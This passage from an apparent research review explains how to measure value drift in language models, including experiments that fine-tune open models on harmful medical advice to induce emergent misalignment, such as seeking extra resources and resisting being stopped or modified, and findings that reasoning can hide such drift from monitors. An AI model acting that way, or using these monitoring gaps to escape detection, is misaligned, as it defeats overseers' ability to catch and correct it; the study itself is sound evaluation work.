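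Repeated monitoring also means running more tests. If each month's reading is compared with the same baseline, the results aren't independent, because an unlucky baseline can cause an alarm every month. A more precise baseline reduces this risk and improves every later comparison. In the example with 40 dilemmas, using fifty repeats for the baseline and five for each monthly reading lowers the detectable change from 11 to 8.3 points. It's better to spread the fifty repeats over several days, in case one day is as unusual as some of Claude Opus 5's were.

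Including some prompts that should show no change helps researchers interpret a significant result. Huang compared two ways of reversing a question in GPT-5.6 Luna and found that a measure of contradictory answers rose by 0.18, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. But the same measure had risen by 0.17 on a dilemma whose prompts were identical in both rounds. Huang therefore didn't count the rise as a clear effect of the new question.

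### Putting a bound on "no change"

A test that finds no significant change may simply have been too weak to find one. Kaplan reports how large a change could still be present, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the researcher tests for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level.)

If measured support for sacrifice falls by 1 point, five repeats of one form give a 90% interval of −7.6 to +5.6 points, and so a bound of ±7.6. Fifty repeats give an interval of −3.1 to +1.1 and a bound of ±3.1. Neither result is significant, but only the second rules out a change of 5 points in the answers to that form.

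Across Huang's repeated prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna's average position shifted by almost zero, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to +0.026 on a scale from −1 to +1. A change of 0.026 on that scale is 1.3 percentage points of support, so the data rule out all but very small changes in the average. Larger changes on individual dilemmas could still have cancelled out.

To have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged model is within a given margin, a study needs a standard error of about a third of that margin. In the example, a margin of ±5 points requires 28 repeats of each dilemma at each date, slightly more than the 25 needed to detect a change of 5 points. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can easily pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

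Researchers can also easily underestimate the smallest effect a planned study can detect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes an experiment with the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs of results. An earlier draft gave the experiment's minimum detectable effect as 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10 points. The planned equivalence margins of 5 points would need about 1,500 pairs unless a pilot shows that pairing reduces the noise.

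### Keeping the items or replacing them

A fixed reference set gives the most precise comparison, because each item's difficulty and subject are the same at both dates. But if researchers publish the items, or a provider trains on the requests it receives, a later version's training data may include the questions and discussion of the right answers. Huang considers it plausible that the study's 20 well-known dilemmas were in the models' training data. Constant exposure largely cancels out when two versions are compared, but an increase between versions can look like drift.

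New items avoid this problem but make small changes much harder to detect. In the running example, suppose the model's endorsement rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across a large pool of dilemmas. With fifty repeats, a fixed set of 40 dilemmas can detect a change of about 3 points. If the researcher draws 40 different dilemmas in June, one set may happen to contain more acceptable sacrifices than the other. The detectable change then rises to about 13 points, and more repeats would hardly lower it.

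Huang tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas and found that its average pull towards the word "no" was 0.085 stronger than on the original set. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.22 stronger to 0.05 weaker, so changing the dilemmas might have had no effect or a substantial one.

Even with a fixed set, the precision depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that only the noise in the answers matters if the conclusion concerns those specific questions. If they stand for a larger pool, the choice of questions adds its own error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, includes both:

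minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √[(*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*r* + *σ*₂²/*r*) / *k*]

Here *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the average noise variances of single answers from the two models, and *ω*² measures how much the true change varies from item to item, so it would be zero if an update moved every item equally. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from about 13 points to 7.5. If only those 198 questions mattered, *ω*² would drop out of the formula, and ten answers per question could detect a change of 3.6 points.

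Answers to paraphrases of one dilemma tend to be correlated, so the paraphrases don't count as separate items in this calculation. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. At temperature 0, each item becomes a firm yes or no, which triples the variance between items if their probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

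Confidence intervals based only on repeated runs leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Messing calls such intervals lower bounds on the uncertainty, and reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for coding agents that uses them. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, though overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal. A drift study that makes claims only about its own items can use the narrower interval, but that interval is too narrow for a claim about the model's values in general. However precisely a study measures a model's answers to 40 dilemmas, it can't show how the model behaves in situations unlike any of them.

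A researcher can combine the two approaches by replacing a few items at a time. If ten of the 40 dilemmas change between readings, the other 30 still allow a direct comparison, and the smallest detectable change rises only from about 3.1 to 3.5 points. Giving the old and new items to the same model version shows how much the replacement alone changes the total. Keeping some items private helps to detect whether the published ones have leaked into training data. If answers to the published items change after an update and answers to the private ones don't, a leak is a likely explanation, provided the two groups gave similar results before.

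## Tests on models whose values were deliberately changed

A detection limit of 3.5 points is a prediction from a formula. To test that prediction, researchers need some models that they know have changed and others that they know have not. Otherwise they can't tell whether an unchanged score means that the model stayed the same or that the instrument missed the change.

Medical researchers face this problem with questionnaires about pain or mobility, and call the ability to detect real change responsiveness. *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* (Angst, 2011) defended the common practice of judging responsiveness by how far scores move after a treatment. In a reply printed with the article, the COSMIN group, which wrote the guidelines for health questionnaires, objected that how far scores move means little unless you know roughly how much the patients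 improved. Suppose a treatment has a moderate effect, and three questionnaires show improvements of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15 standard deviations. The one showing 0.4 is probably the best, because the one showing 0.8, though it looks the most sensitive, may overstate the improvement.

A researcher can train copies of an open language model on different amounts of harmful material, whereas a doctor can't make patients improve by a chosen amount. The researcher can also test an unmodified copy as often as necessary.

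### Bad medical advice in measured doses

Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. The training data was 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Training on the harmful answers, like training on the insecure code that Costa and Vicente used, can cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Kaplan trained one copy of each model on correct answers only, one on harmful answers only, and others on mixtures. Every copy of a model had the same questions and the same amount of training, so only the share of harmful answers differed.

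Most comparisons used the copy trained only on correct advice as the reference, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama refused by 19 percentage points, and the share that Qwen refused with reasoning off by 31 points. In a comparison with the untouched models, these drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

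The share of harmful examples in the training data doesn't measure how far a model's values have moved. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some hidden behaviours are strongest when only part of the training data is poisoned.

Kaplan's instrument had three sets of questions. Thirty questions on self-interest tested whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set had 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Kaplan asked each question in the first two sets in six paraphrases, and collected two free-text answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.7. A separate language model sorted the replies into categories, only one of which counted as aligned, so a reply that hedged about taking extra resources, for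 example, did not count. The score is the percentage of aligned replies.

Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times, much as Gringras resampled models. Each question's paraphrases were kept together because their answers tend to agree. In one comparison, this agreement tripled the variance, so treating every reply as independent would have made the confidence interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

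Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight because they had shown the clearest drops in a pilot, but wrote new questions for the main study. Training on harmful advice alone lowered Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points in the pilot, with reasoning on, and by 12 on the new questions, a kind of shrinkage that is common when effects are picked from a pilot.

### Readings of unchanged models

The null test compared the two sets of answers from each of 40 model configurations. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests. In total, there were three false positives in 120 comparisons, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

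This test accounts for randomness in a model's answers but not for differences between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a later server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, and the interval for that difference narrowly excluded zero. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan left out replies that took no position, which often resulted from Qwen misreading the question. Changing servers may therefore have affected how often Qwen misread questions more than how self-interested it was.

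Kaplan also tested Qwen after changing the conversation instead of the weights. The prompt began with 100 medical exchanges, written as if Qwen had given harmful advice each time. The self-interest score differed by only 0.9 points from the score after 100 exchanges of correct advice, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 2.5 points. But the completed answers alone would not show that Qwen left 55 of 790 prompts unanswered after the harmful advice, because it ran out of room while reasoning, compared with none after the correct advice.

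The smallest change that each comparison could detect 80% of the time depended on the model and the questions:

| Model | Aligned on self-interest | Detectable change, self-interest | Detectable change, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 points | 11 to 15 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8 points | 22 to 23 points |
| Llama | about 63% | 8 to 11 points | about 20 points |

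The limits for harmful requests are high because that set has only 35 questions and no paraphrases. For self-interest, detecting a change of 5 points in Llama or in Qwen without reasoning would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. A better classifier would hardly help, because the current one contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

Measured by the underlying shift, the readings without reasoning are at least as sensitive as Qwen's with reasoning on. Qwen with reasoning on seems the most sensitive, but its score is close to the top of the scale, where answers are steadier and the same shift moves them less. On the logistic curve that Huang used, a shift that lowers a score of 95% by 3.2 points would lower a score of 85% by about 8 points and a score of 63% by about 13.

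### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each copy's self-interest score and that of the copy trained on correct advice. The last two columns give the share of new medical questions that Qwen answered harmfully.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
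|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared to resist the training until harmful answers made up 90% of it. With reasoning off, the same weights had drifted clearly at 50%. (The fall of 4.7 points at 25% is too small to separate from noise.)

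With reasoning on, the test at 75% found no change, and its 90% interval of −2.9 to +0.9 points was narrow enough that imprecision doesn't explain the result. A second copy trained on the same mixture gave a similar result. These intervals don't account for a possible 3-point difference between servers, but that difference is far smaller than the drift that appeared without reasoning.

The exact size of that drift is less certain. Two later experiments remeasured the 75% copy with reasoning off and found falls of 20.9 and 22.9 points, compared with 30.4 the first time. All three falls are much larger than anything Kaplan found with reasoning on.

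Reasoning also raised the reference copy's score from 88% to 97%, close enough to the maximum to make differences harder to detect. On a logistic curve, a shift that lowers a score from 88% to 57%, as in the first experiment without reasoning, would lower a score of 97% by about 12 points. Even the smallest of the three estimates implies a fall of 6 or 7 points, which the instrument should have detected. The ceiling can therefore explain only part of the difference between the two settings.

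Even brief reasoning hid much of the drift. When Kaplan cut Qwen off after 256 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, the fall at 75% shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7, although the model had usually not finished reasoning. At 100%, the fall shrank from 39.8 points to 20.4. Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence. At 75%, the fall was about 15 points with either filler and 23 with nothing before the answer. Filler may therefore have hidden some of the drift, but this comparison is less certain.

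One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen behaves when it answers directly. Another is that the model's original safety training can override the new inclination when the model reasons. Fine-tuning on the same advice with reasoning included would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the missing reasoning was responsible, the drift should then appear with reasoning on.

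The reasoning text gave little sign that Qwen was concealing bad intentions. At 75%, only six of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. This check is rough because Kaplan validated the classifier only on answers.

Kaplan may also have missed some drift by discarding the longest replies. In the main experiments, if Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. Even the copy trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and required an answer, the 75% copy showed a small but detectable fall of 4.4 points.

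### Whether to test with reasoning on or off

For a product that always reasons, the answers given after reasoning are the right measure of what its users get. Bad advice in a setting that a hospital never uses would be a poor reason to tell the hospital that its chatbot had become dangerous. The 75% copy gave almost the same answers to the self-interest questions as the reference copy, and the instrument measured this correctly.

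But monitoring is often meant to catch problems before users notice them. The score without reasoning was much better for this, because it showed drift at a harmful share of 50%, while the score with reasoning stayed flat until 90%. Two updates could each leave the score with reasoning unchanged while moving the model closer to the point where its answers suddenly get worse.

It is also hard to guarantee that a model always reasons. Operators shorten reasoning to save money, and some models skip it on their own, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in nearly all of Huang's calls at the low-effort setting. If a company tests a model at high effort but sells access at low effort, it has not tested the configuration its customers use.

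Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting the difference. Researchers who have the weights can also read the model's internal activity. Kaplan used published code that measures how far a model has moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. When 75% of the advice it was trained on was harmful, Qwen had moved 71% as far as the copy trained only on harmful advice. But training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making Qwen's answers more self-interested. The internal reading is a good way to detect that a model has changed, but researchers need to compare it with the reading after a matched harmless update to tell whether the change is bad.

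Testing without reasoning doesn't always reveal the worst behaviour either. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found the reverse pattern in four older Qwen3 models that they had not fine-tuned. The models gave harmful responses to 7% to 15% of harmful requests with reasoning off and 14% to 23% with reasoning on, and the rate rose in every model. The researchers suggest that long reasoning can lead a model to focus on how to fulfil a request instead of whether it should.

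It is also unclear how far Kaplan's result extends to larger models. Kaplan notes that an earlier study by Chua and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave misaligned answers with reasoning on after being trained on harmful medical advice alone. That finding agrees with the bottom row of the table, but the study didn't test intermediate shares of harmful advice.

### Moral foundations before and after harmful training

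Kaplan's detection limits apply when a classifier sorts free-text answers to questions that have a designated right answer. They don't apply to a standard value questionnaire, which collects ratings, often has only a few items per value, and may have no right answers. A questionnaire needs its own tests on changed and unchanged models.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models completed the 36-item successor to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality. The models rated every statement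 ten times from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), at a temperature of 1.

The paper gives the scores on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. The table shows the largest model's scores converted back to the five-point scale, taking −0.5 as the highest rating. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Foundation | Original model | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
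|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 (0.0) | 2.0 (0.1) | 5.0 (0.1) | 4.9 (0.7) | 5.0 (0.0) |
| Equality | 2.1 (0.8) | 4.3 (1.3) | 2.8 (1.2) | 4.8 (0.6) | 2.5 (1.2) |
| Proportionality | 4.4 (0.7) | 2.0 (0.2) | 5.0 (0.2) | 4.7 (0.8) | 4.3 (1.0) |
| Loyalty | 3.4 (0.8) | 2.5 (0.9) | 3.6 (0.8) | 4.8 (0.4) | 4.3 (0.7) |
| Authority | 4.2 (0.6) | 2.0 (0.2) | 4.4 (0.5) | 4.6 (1.0) | 4.0 (1.3) |
| Purity | 2.1 (1.0) | 3.9 (1.1) | 2.5 (1.0) | 4.2 (1.4) | 2.7 (1.4) |

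The questionnaire clearly detected the effect of training on wrong trivia. The model stopped endorsing care, proportionality and authority, and started endorsing equality and purity. After the corrective training, it mostly returned to its earlier profile. These changes are much larger than sampling noise. If the standard deviations describe single ratings, an average of 60 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of at most 0.13 points, so a change of about half a point would be detectable.

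Training on insecure code had a different effect. The model rated all six foundations above 4, which made it look more moral. Yet in a separate test with 320 provocative prompts, its harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The care score fell only from 5.0 to 4.9, so a monitor that checked for a drop in that score would not have flagged the change.

A habit of agreeing would produce high ratings on everything, and the smaller models showed a similar pattern in the other direction. After exposure to wrong trivia, the mid-sized model's averages for the six foundations all fell between 2.5 and 2.8. Like ChatGPT's scores in the early personality tests by Gupta and colleagues, these averages look more like a preference for part of the scale than a set of moral priorities.

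Averaging the ratings across all three model sizes hides most of this variation. On average, training on wrong trivia lowered the rating by about one point, and training on insecure code raised it by about half a point. When Vaugrante and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, the average rating fell by only 0.3 points. They attribute the inconsistent results partly to ambiguous questionnaire items and note that models trained on code often gave random or irrelevant replies.

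Most of the published differences are statistically significant. But the tests treat repeated ratings as separate observations, so they show little about how much a second model trained on the same data would differ.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether they were, for example, harmful or harmless, and these answers tracked the changes better. Across 15 original, misaligned and realigned models, self-described misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness, far above the 0.09 that Contreras found across 25 different models. This supports the idea that an instrument that ranks models poorly can still register a change within one model. However, after training on secure code, the smallest model described itself as less misaligned than before, but its measured harmfulness didn't fall.

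A more specific test would try to change one moral foundation and check that the others do not change. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) is a step towards this. It reports attempts to push models towards chosen foundations and compares the results with each model's baseline.

### Changes across released editions

Deliberate fine-tuning can change a model's values much more than an ordinary update does. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) covers ordinary updates. According to Kaplan, it traces changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models but doesn't state the smallest change its measurements could detect.

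That makes it hard to tell how much of a difference between editions is drift. Estimating drift requires at least knowing how much scores vary when the same edition answers the same questionnaire again with the same settings. This variation has to be measured separately for each model, because repeated ratings varied about 30 times as much for Grok 4 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the persona experiments by Costa and colleagues. A 0.2-point difference between editions could therefore be solid evidence of drift for one model but within the range of noise for another.

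The error estimate should also include variation between days and servers, and between wordings if the claim goes beyond one form. Some models may have changed much more than others, so a claim about an industry-wide trend must also account for how much the change varied across the 14 models.

If no model has changed and each reading has a standard error of 0.1 points, two readings of the same model will still differ by 0.11 points on average, ignoring direction. A study that averaged the sizes of the changes would therefore report drift where there was none. If it also tested five moral foundations separately in one pair of editions from each of 14 models, it would run 70 tests and could expect three or four false positives.

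Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, made the kind of comparison that is needed, though with trustworthiness benchmarks instead of value questionnaires. They tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks, using three prompt templates per benchmark, for 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers. They then calculated how large the average change between neighbouring generations would be if nothing had drifted, and found that the actual average was well above it. They also report that the result held when they left out any one benchmark or model family.

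That reference accounts for chance variation, but not for the possibility that a new model generation responds differently to a prompt template or answer format. To rule that out, a researcher would have to check whether the measured change is similar across several templates and formats.
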